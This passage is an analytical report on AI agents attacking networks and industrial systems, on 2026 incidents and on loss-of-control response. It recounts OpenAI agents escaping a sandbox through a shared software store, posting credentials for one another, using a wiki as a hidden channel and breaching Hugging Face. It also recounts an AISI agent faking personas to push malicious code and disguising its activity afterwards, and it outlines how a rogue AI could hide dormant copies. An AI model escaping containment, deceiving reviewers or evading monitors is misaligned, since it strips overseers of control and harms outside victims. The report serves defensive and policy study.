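The gap between the first two rows means that a model's general reputation is a poor predictor of its ability on industrial networks. The low scores may not last. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the company had used a fairly simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and that a more capable one could have improved the results.

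A plan may identify the right sequence of machines and still fail because one of them is off. The Frenos test cannot measure how often that would happen, since no machine had to respond. If the target information described a pump controller as open to program changes, the plan would be based on that description, even if the controller's switch were set to block changes on the day of an attack.

An agent that carries out a bad plan could still cause damage. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them, much as the Slammer worm's traffic disrupted monitoring at Davis-Besse. A controller's mode switch offers little protection from this, because even in the run position the controller has to receive a command before it can reject it.

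Tests on individual controllers have examined how a model can help a human attacker. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack PLCs of the kind that water utilities use. This is relevant to attacks like those of July 2026, in which people chose the targets. It is weaker evidence about an AI system outside human control, which would have to carry out the whole attack without human help.

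### What was on, and who was watching

Nearly every test gave the agent a live network and let it work undisturbed.

| Test | What the agent had at the start | Equipment off, locked or human-gated | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Access to the network | None reported | None |
| AISI, Zero Energy | A head start, through a setup error | None reported | No security team; stronger controls |
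| Booz Allen, model factory | Address ranges; a breached perimeter in the 16-minute run | A local setting on a motor; human sign-off before physical actions | Firewalls and security software; no human team reported |
| Frenos | Information about targets | No live equipment | No live defence |

In the Booz Allen test, the rules told the models to pause for human sign-off before anything physical happened, and the people approving the action wanted the test to continue. At a real plant, human sign-off would have to work even against an agent that tries to avoid it or mislead the person in charge. The test shows that the models could reach the point of moving a machine, but not whether a reluctant operator could have stopped them there.

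Researchers have varied the attacker much more than the plant. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced an index of how well AI models can attack a real network autonomously. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos completed the attack at first, but that other models closed the gap when given a cheap harness. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* varied the amount of computing power and found that a tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%, without requiring more skill from the person running the model.

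In these comparisons, the outcome changed even though the network stayed the same. A plant that is safe only because it is too difficult for today's models can therefore lose that protection through a new model, a better harness or a larger budget. The plant's owner can't control those changes, but can control which machines are on and which switches are open.

### Measured speeds and slow responders

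Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that an autonomous attacker took full control of a domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, in 6 minutes. The attack was part of research for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers. The paper compares this with a traditional security team, which needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval.

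Even if the alert had come at the start of the attack, the approval would have arrived 39 minutes after the takeover. The real delay would be longer because the 45 minutes do not include the time to notice the attack or to carry out what the commander approved. The figures come from an ordinary IT network and from research for a product that Booz Allen sells, so they may not apply to a particular plant. But the response time is plausible. In the 2015 Ukrainian attack, about an hour passed before operators at one company cut off the human attackers, who were working by hand.

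Even if faster approval halved the team's time to about 22 minutes, the team would still be 16 minutes late for the 6-minute takeover and about 6 minutes late for an agent that needed 16 minutes to reach a control network. By contrast, the quickest Zero Energy run took more than five hours, so a team that was watching would have had several chances to intervene.

A key switch does not depend on anyone noticing the agent, because somebody has to go to the machine to turn it. In a hypothetical utility with 50 key switches, an agent with access for 45 minutes would find an average of 0.12 of them open. An agent that works ten times as fast would find no more, because the number depends on how long the access lasts. Speed therefore has hardly any effect on this safeguard, although it weakens those that rely on people noticing the agent in time.

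An agent can get past a key switch by waiting for the next update. Thomas told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience", and Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin added that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. Utilities with key switches therefore still need to find intruders, but they have days rather than minutes to do it.

Utilities also need to remove everything an intruder leaves behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in tests of AI-assisted hacking, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress. If a utility cleans up only partly after an incident, the next agent may need less time than tests that start from a clean network would predict.

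Automatic disconnection is another possible response to a 6-minute attack. A program that cuts a connection at the first serious alert could act within seconds. It would also act on false alarms, and each time the operators would lose their remote view of the plant. Any pump that stops when it loses a reading from another site would also shut down. Automatic disconnection suits plants that can run under local control for a while, as the Polish wind farms did.

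### An experiment on readiness

To measure how much readiness limits an agent, researchers would have to keep the model, harness, computing budget and starting access the same and change only the state of the equipment. The US Department of Energy describes a tool, Stormbreaker, that lets users vary one component of a test, such as the environment, and measure the effect. *CritBench* (2026) provides an open-source framework for testing agents on digital substations. Either could be a starting point, although a physical testbed like Booz Allen's would be better for questions about keys and breakers.

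Five arrangements would cover most of what plant owners need to know:

| State of the equipment | What a comparison with the first row would show |
|---|---|
| All running, switches in remote, sessions always open | Starting point for the comparison |
| The same, but switches in run | How much the switch protects |
| The same as the first row, but a person must open each session | What ending standing access achieves |
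| Some controllers off, with remote start | Whether agents find and use the wake path |
| The same controllers off, behind breakers that only a hand can close | What a physical step adds to being off |

For each arrangement, researchers would record how many controllers the agent could command after each minute. This would measure the reachable set, which the worked example had to assume. Some runs should last long enough to include a maintenance visit, because an agent might wait for one. The people who open sessions should not know which requests come from the agent, or they would be more suspicious than real staff.

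Half the runs should have active defenders. RAND argues that tests of AI attackers need them, and AISI said in April that it planned to add monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. With defenders present, the researchers should time the recovery as well as the attack, because a locked controller may take longer to repair, a disadvantage of dormancy that the existing tests cannot detect.

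The number of runs would be manageable. If agents succeed 90% of the time on the fully running plant, about 20 runs of each arrangement would usually be enough to detect a fall to 50%. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 60 runs of each. The quickest Zero Energy run cost $50 in computing, and at that rate 100 runs would cost about $5,000. Defenders, and technicians to reset the equipment after each run, would cost much more.

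The result of a test could depend on which outcome researchers measure. If they counted only altered programs, the mode switch would almost certainly look effective, even if the agent could still stop a pump from an operator's screen. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* uses a broader measure in a pilot test that includes a simulated water-treatment system, scoring agents partly on whether the system remains available. The equivalent measure for a test of readiness would be whether water kept flowing at a safe pressure and, if it didn't, for how long.

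## Incident reports: what AI agents reached in 2026

Several times during 2026, AI agents acted on computer systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. Nobody had prepared these systems for an experiment, so the incidents show what agents do with whatever happens to be switched on and connected. The largest involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three of the four cases below arose while an organisation was training or testing agents. In the fourth, a human intruder used an AI model to attack a water utility.

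| Incident in 2026 | On and connected | Stayed out of reach | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | A shared software store with a path to the internet; Hugging Face's live servers | No direct internet connection from the test environment | Many runs ended early; Hugging Face revoked credentials |
| Public wiki, May to June | A disused website that still accepted edits | Nothing that the agents are known to have tried | Not known; deleting pages did not stop the posts |
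| AISI test, July | The open internet | The code of an open-source project | The project's maintainer refused the change |
| Monterrey water utility, January | An industrial gateway with a login page | Equipment behind the gateway | A password |

### A closed test environment with one shared service

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, an internal software store that could fetch files from outside, because the agents needed to install software. Many workloads used the same login for Artifactory.

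The sandboxes were therefore not air-gapped. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out by exploiting a flaw in the store. As at Natanz, the route across was one people used for routine supplies. Unlike Stuxnet, OpenAI's agents had a live connection and could react to what they found.

The agents could also leave messages for one another in the store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. When one agent found working credentials, it posted them and others used them. An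 estimate of one agent's reachable set would have missed this, since each agent could soon use any access the others had gained.

OpenAI had already reset the store once. The agents' traffic overloaded it on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The rebuilt store had no old messages, and OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared login. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC, and OpenAI dates the next successful internet access to 00:06, about three hours later.

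The reset cleaned the store but did not change the research model responsible for most of the attack. That model had trained while agents were already using the store for messages and internet access, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. An operator who restores a system to a known good state after an AI incident may therefore face the same attempt again as soon as the agents restart.

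OpenAI later removed the store from this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. In its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls.

### Credentials that still worked

Hugging Face's servers were running and processed datasets that users uploaded, as the service requires. The agents got their first access with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 credentials that still worked. This access already existed, so neither OpenAI nor the agents had to create it.

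The agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. It is hard to attribute this to a barrier, because the stolen credentials allowed changes to some users' accounts, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents with a different aim might have altered more.

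In OpenAI's own software store, the agents replaced a trusted file with one they controlled. A test machine would have run the substitute only if it started or restarted and fetched the file, and OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In this case, a machine that kept running was safer than one that was restarted. Starting a dormant system is itself a risk if the system loads its software from a shared source that an agent has altered.

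A code repository at Hugging Face required approval to make a permanent change, but not to run the proposed code. When the agents proposed a change, an automatic test started and ran a small program they had supplied. The change never became part of the product.

Credentials also let the agents create new connections. On 19 July, agents with access to OpenAI's cloud account set up new network equipment there, potentially exposing some internal systems to traffic from the internet. They needed only the authority to request the equipment, as with reserve cloud capacity.

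Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had found that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. These failures did little to limit the agents, because an agent that was refused could try something else, and another agent might already have found a way around the refusal.

Revoking credentials worked, at least in the short term. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one told the others that its credential was invalid. Another took the error for a temporary fault and decided to wait. But this was a mild test of revocation, because a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs.

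### The hours between an alert and a stop

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were attacking the company's own research systems on 19 July when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 14:43 the agents had stolen credentials, which they used to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that these secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 15:59 the agents took full control of an underlying machine.

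OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. It expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On that timetable, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the secrets.

An earlier alert had not led to a stop. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Because the run continued by default, any doubt about stopping it left the agents running. If a flagged run had to halt until somebody approved a restart, the same doubt would have kept it halted. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is a partial step towards this.

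Staff eventually extended containment to the model itself. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and they locked down the stored copies. They then found another version they had overlooked, much as water utilities overlook forgotten modems. It was still running with little traffic, and they shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack material. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could download and run on their own servers. A defensive tool that has never handled real attack data may be unavailable when it is needed, even if it is switched on. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident.

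### A disused wiki that still accepted edits

DSEwiki is a German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes it as long dormant, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its readiness state was only idle, however, because it still accepted new edits.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on timed tasks that involved finding information on the web. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents discovered that they could write to a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes how they collaborated on the tasks for weeks. Researchers later counted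 roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits.

The wiki's administrator began deleting the pages, but the site remained open to edits and the agents kept posting. Locking it against edits would have stopped the posts. According to NDTV, the activity stopped abruptly on 22 June.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and had posted more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. These agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to break out of anything to write on these sites.

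One case in that report suggests that "read-only" internet access is difficult to enforce. Agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Their requests contained database queries and one user's access key, all of which ended up in a public log. Requesting a page also sends information to the site, so a rule that only blocks editing still lets agents send data out. CISA was similarly wary of "read only" software settings after the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

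A disused service has fewer people to notice misuse. The same number of edits on a busy wiki would probably have drawn complaints within days. Outside researchers found the messages and published their report on 4 September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks.

### Internet access left on in a British test

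AISI left internet access on for its July test so that agents could download tools and the results would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

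Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. That means 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, or about 21%, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, or about 3%. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. These percentages are uncertain, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and later agents found and used them.

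AISI regarded one case as the most serious. An agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The code needed approval to take effect, so either a refusal or no reply would leave the project unchanged.

Requiring two keys, or two approvals, protects a project more than requiring one only if the project knows that two different people gave them. A project that treated supportive comments as a second opinion would have received several from one agent, posted under the names of invented people.

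One refusal is weak evidence of how well maintainers' review works. If maintainers wrongly accepted 30% of proposals like this one, they would still refuse any single proposal 70% of the time. A member of the public also avoided harm by opening suspicious code in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

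No agent tried to break out of the sandbox around AISI's internal systems. The open internet connection may have given the agents enough to work with. OpenAI's agents started without a connection and put a great deal of effort into getting one. Leaving access on isn't necessarily safer, though, because it let AISI's agents contact strangers without overcoming any barrier.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The agents therefore spent most of their time undetected. Live monitoring might have stopped them days earlier, whereas a faster shutdown would have saved less than an hour. AISI is now introducing live monitoring and will require a justification for each test that includes internet access.

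### An industrial gateway in Monterrey

Only the Monterrey case brought an AI model close to physical equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates the intrusion to January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government organisations. An unidentified person directed it and used AI tools extensively.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the utility's OT without being given any industrial background. The gateway was on, and its login page was reachable. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had entered the OT network.

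The barrier that held was a password, which is ordinary hardening. The gateway's login page was always reachable, which left the utility more exposed because the password could be guessed at any hour. If staff had opened remote login only for planned work, there would have been far fewer attempts to guess the password, and the gateway could still have sent readings to the office.

Claude contributed by identifying the gateway. If a general-purpose model can identify an industrial server, a utility has less reason to hope that an intruder who knows only office computers will overlook it. Dragos' account cannot show what would have happened after a successful login. A gateway with live sessions to controllers, like the one in the Booz Allen test, would have given the intruder immediate control, while one that only collected readings would have given much less.

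### What a high approval rate means

Human gates are also part of ordinary work with AI agents. Coding agents can ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. An approval rate does not measure mistakes, so a gate may still be useful even if users approve nearly every request.

Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approves 950. The 50 refusals might include all 10 harmful requests or none of them, and the approval rate would be 95% either way. The rate can prove wrongful approvals only when there are fewer refusals than harmful requests. If the user had approved 995 requests, at least 5 of them would have been harmful.

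When 95% of requests are approved, the user reads 20 for every one worth refusing, and it would be natural to start reading them less carefully. An organisation could allow low-risk actions in advance, which would leave fewer routine requests and more time for the rest.

To measure wrongful approvals, the organisation would need to know which requests were harmful, so it could mix in test requests that look dangerous but have no effect. If users approved 10 out of 200, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. The true rate might be higher for an agent that adapts to its reviewer. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

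Some dataset owners on Hugging Face personally approve each person who wants access. During the incident, the agents sent requests to such owners, and Wijk and colleagues found that a few agreed while others did not reply. An owner who agreed may have followed the usual procedure correctly and had no means of knowing that the applicant was an AI agent acting out of bounds, so the approval would not appear as an error in the owner's records.

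AI reviewers can take over part of this work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can check actions that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. As with human reviewers, whether that is enough depends on whether a flag ends the agent's run or blocks only one action.

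Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the agents' records, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is a practical example of why two models with similar training may not count as two independent reviewers, though it does not show that Codex's reviewer has the same fault.

### Few incidents, mostly in test settings

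These cases don't show how often agents go out of bounds in customers' hands, because OpenAI and AISI had both turned off safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's later experiments, its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in production.

Some of the tasks were also unusually likely to provoke cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In AISI's test, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI notes that agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

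After incidents of its own, Anthropic tested whether agents would behave better if they did not think everything was a simulation. It changed a record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a single agent, and that in some cases the model tried to stop the task.

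The list is incomplete. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said after the Hugging Face attack that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and outsiders revealed the wiki. An incident that affected only a developer's internal systems would have had no outside victim to report it.

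None of the four incidents is known to have caused physical damage. They also don't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost. The incidents provide good evidence about standing access and always-on services, which the agents used repeatedly, but almost none about stronger forms of dormancy. No agent in these accounts faced a machine behind a hand-operated breaker or a controller with its key in the run position.

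## Exercises and response plans for loss of control

OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI could end the 2026 incidents by revoking credentials and stopping runs, because they still controlled the computers involved. Nobody has yet had to respond to an AI system that has spread beyond anyone's control, so the evidence about such a response comes from exercises and written plans. Exercises can show what decision-makers would want to use in a crisis but don't have, though not how a real AI would behave, because the organisers decide what the AI does.

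### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played a National Security Council committee advising the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

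The scenario began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that AI agents with no known motive had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

At first, participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but they wanted China's help locking down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. Because they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

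In every run, participants wanted to shut down the equipment at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. In effect, they were asking about the infrastructure's readiness. They wanted a more precise list of what to unplug and a way to coordinate with the companies that build and run the equipment. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical in case the equipment was already compromised.

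Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They therefore put their hopes in preparation, especially backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Participants in one run added that they would need a trusted means of communication, since the AI would probably have compromised ordinary networks.

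RAND had written the AI's spread into the scenario, so the pessimism partly reflects the script. The lack of a list is a more reliable finding, because participants needed one before they knew that an AI was involved, and would have needed one against human attackers too. The exercises did not test whether a list or a plan would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest giving participants some of the missing capabilities in future runs, which would begin to test this.

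### Slow monitoring and unclear thresholds

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research organisation, held two exercises in April and June 2025 about a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. IST concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also reports a gap in people's understanding of the consequences. IST ran the exercises to test its belief that policymakers knew too little about the subject, and organisers who expect a gap may write a scenario that exposes one. The July 2026 incidents have since provided better support for the finding about monitoring, because OpenAI was slow to act on an alert and AISI was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

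Responders also need to agree on when an incident becomes an emergency. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, so delaying the decision could do more harm than making it imperfectly.

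IST's warning scale shows how hard it is to set a threshold. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where attempts to regain control no longer work. IST put the summer 2026 incidents at Level 2. However, one sign of Level 4 is that three or more warning indicators appear in a single case, and IST found three in the AISI incident: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. That incident belongs at Level 4 if one sign is enough, but at Level 2 if Level 4 also requires widespread incidents and measurable harm. Officials need to settle such questions before an incident, since they will have little time to do so during one.

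China has part of this structure in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for generative AI set four severity levels and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still think the measures for reducing catastrophic risk in advance are underdeveloped.

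Some Western rules focus on reporting. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such reports can warn others and help with recovery, but they would come too late to contain an agent that crosses a factory network in 16 minutes.

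### Containment through the infrastructure an AI needs

Gruetzemacher starts with what an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. An AI would need all five to function globally, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. They are listed roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people, from least to most.

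The framework has three classes of containment, and the measures in each depend on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

| Class | Extent | Accident: automatic circuit breakers | Adversary: stepwise escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one data centre | Kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
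| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, much as trading programs do in a sudden stock market crash. Breaking the connection between the systems stops the process, so a circuit breaker, a preset automatic cut-off that operators can reset quickly, suits this kind of incident. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already use them. An adversarial AI would adapt to whatever people do, so Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level and kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

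Responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its overloaded software store, which would have been enough after an ordinary traffic fault, but the agents soon got out again. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and so doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary in time.

Gruetzemacher also wants systems to be left disconnected if their circuit breaker fails or an attacker compromises it. Like any automatic disconnection, this suits a data centre better than a plant whose pumps depend on the connection.

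Other measures would have to be in place long before an incident. Following RAND's argument about physical limits, Gruetzemacher proposes keeping a rapid physical shutdown for all large-scale power generation and distribution, which no cyberattack alone could bypass. Restarting would be slow and would require two people to prove their identity physically. Autonomous robots would need regular authorisation from a system under human control and would stop if it didn't arrive. Their hardware would enforce this.

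Under both proposals, doing nothing is safe as far as the AI is concerned, but a power station that is hard to restart endangers anyone who depends on it. Blackouts would last longer after a false alarm, or if an intruder tricked staff into using the shutdown. Gruetzemacher offers these measures as examples for experts to refine and does not estimate their cost.

### Copies that outlast the shutdown

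Containment stops an incident from spreading but leaves its cause in place. If operators cut the power to a data centre, the AI's files remain on the disks, and the AI may restart when the power returns. Gruetzemacher describes lifting containment too early as resetting the clock.

An adversarial AI could also prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, it hides parts of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports indicate that people are relaxing the restrictions. Dormancy would then help the AI, because an inactive copy gives investigators little activity to detect and can restart without human approval.

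Investigators need to find every copy. Suppose an AI has left 500 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will miss five on average, and their chance of finding all 500 is under 1%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each copy, their chance of finding them all is only about 61%.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, or restoring power while networks stay off. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that no copy of the AI remains, but would be enormously expensive. Operators could also bring machines back in small groups that cannot contact one another, so that a missed copy could reach only one group. These measures all prolong the shutdown, which harms people more each day it lasts.

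### RAND's three global options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. He looks for measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

| Option | Purpose | Harm to people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI | Take computing power away from the rogue AI, or find and delete it | The new AI could escape control too | An AI restrained enough to control may be too weak to win |
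| Internet shutdown | Stop the rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industrial control and other services | Traffic can take other routes |
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics and power supply the AI needs | Widespread loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment |

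Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might not stop an AI, which could use the addresses directly. Disconnecting the physical links would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic. Vermeer concludes that a prompt physical disconnection isn't feasible unless parts of the internet are first rebuilt to allow it. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI on the machines it had reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to organise the work.

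The electromagnetic pulse is the least attractive option. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 nuclear detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field inside it tenfold, so large data centres might survive while the surrounding power grid did not. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

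A counter-AI would do less direct damage, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work, but nobody has built one for this purpose. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Responders would therefore need some data centres running and free of the rogue AI, which conflicts with shutting them all down.

Vermeer considers none of the three likely to be reliable and puts more weight on prevention and on plans agreed with partners in advance. He suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse if responders can identify the machines involved, which again requires knowing what is running and where. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement about preparation is less independent than it may look.

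### The cost of shutting down late

An emergency shutdown is disruptive because people are using the systems. If a utility has already closed a remote connection it rarely needed, nobody will be relying on that connection when a crisis comes. Officials who don't know which systems are compromised also have to shut down many that are not.

The expense of a shutdown affects when officials can act. Gruetzemacher's rule is that an incident should threaten roughly as much damage as the containment measure would cause. If officials are unsure whether the threat is real, they should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the threat is real. If a shutdown cost $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage (both figures are invented), it would be worthwhile once that probability exceeded 20%. If fewer systems were on to begin with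 and backups were ready, the shutdown might cost $2 billion and be worthwhile above 2%. Officials could then act on much weaker evidence, probably before the AI had reached as many machines.

However, keeping systems off costs money every year, and an emergency may never come. If spending $100 million a year made a shutdown $18 billion cheaper, the saving alone would justify the expense only if the yearly chance of needing a shutdown exceeded about 0.6%. Earlier action would add to the benefit, but no one has a reliable estimate of how likely a shutdown is to be needed.

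Some systems have to be ready because others will be switched off. RAND's participants asked for communications, manual controls and backups for finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher adds medicine supplies and spare power capacity, and argues that leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown if they think the public can't survive it. A rule to switch off as much as possible would need exceptions for all of these resources, which would help only if the AI couldn't reach them.

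### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

Owners are meanwhile installing AI in the plants that such a response would have to protect. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies in seven countries, advises them on how to do so. It covers AI systems that owners choose to install, but its precautions would also limit a system that stopped following instructions.

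The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants. When an AI changes control logic, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies recommend safety thresholds and independent sensor readings that prompt a person to step in.

If the AI fails, the process it supports should return to conventional automation or manual operation. This is a better default for a waterworks than disconnecting everything, because the water keeps flowing while the AI is off. This fallback depends on staff who can still run the plant, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode their skills. They suggest training operators to check an AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

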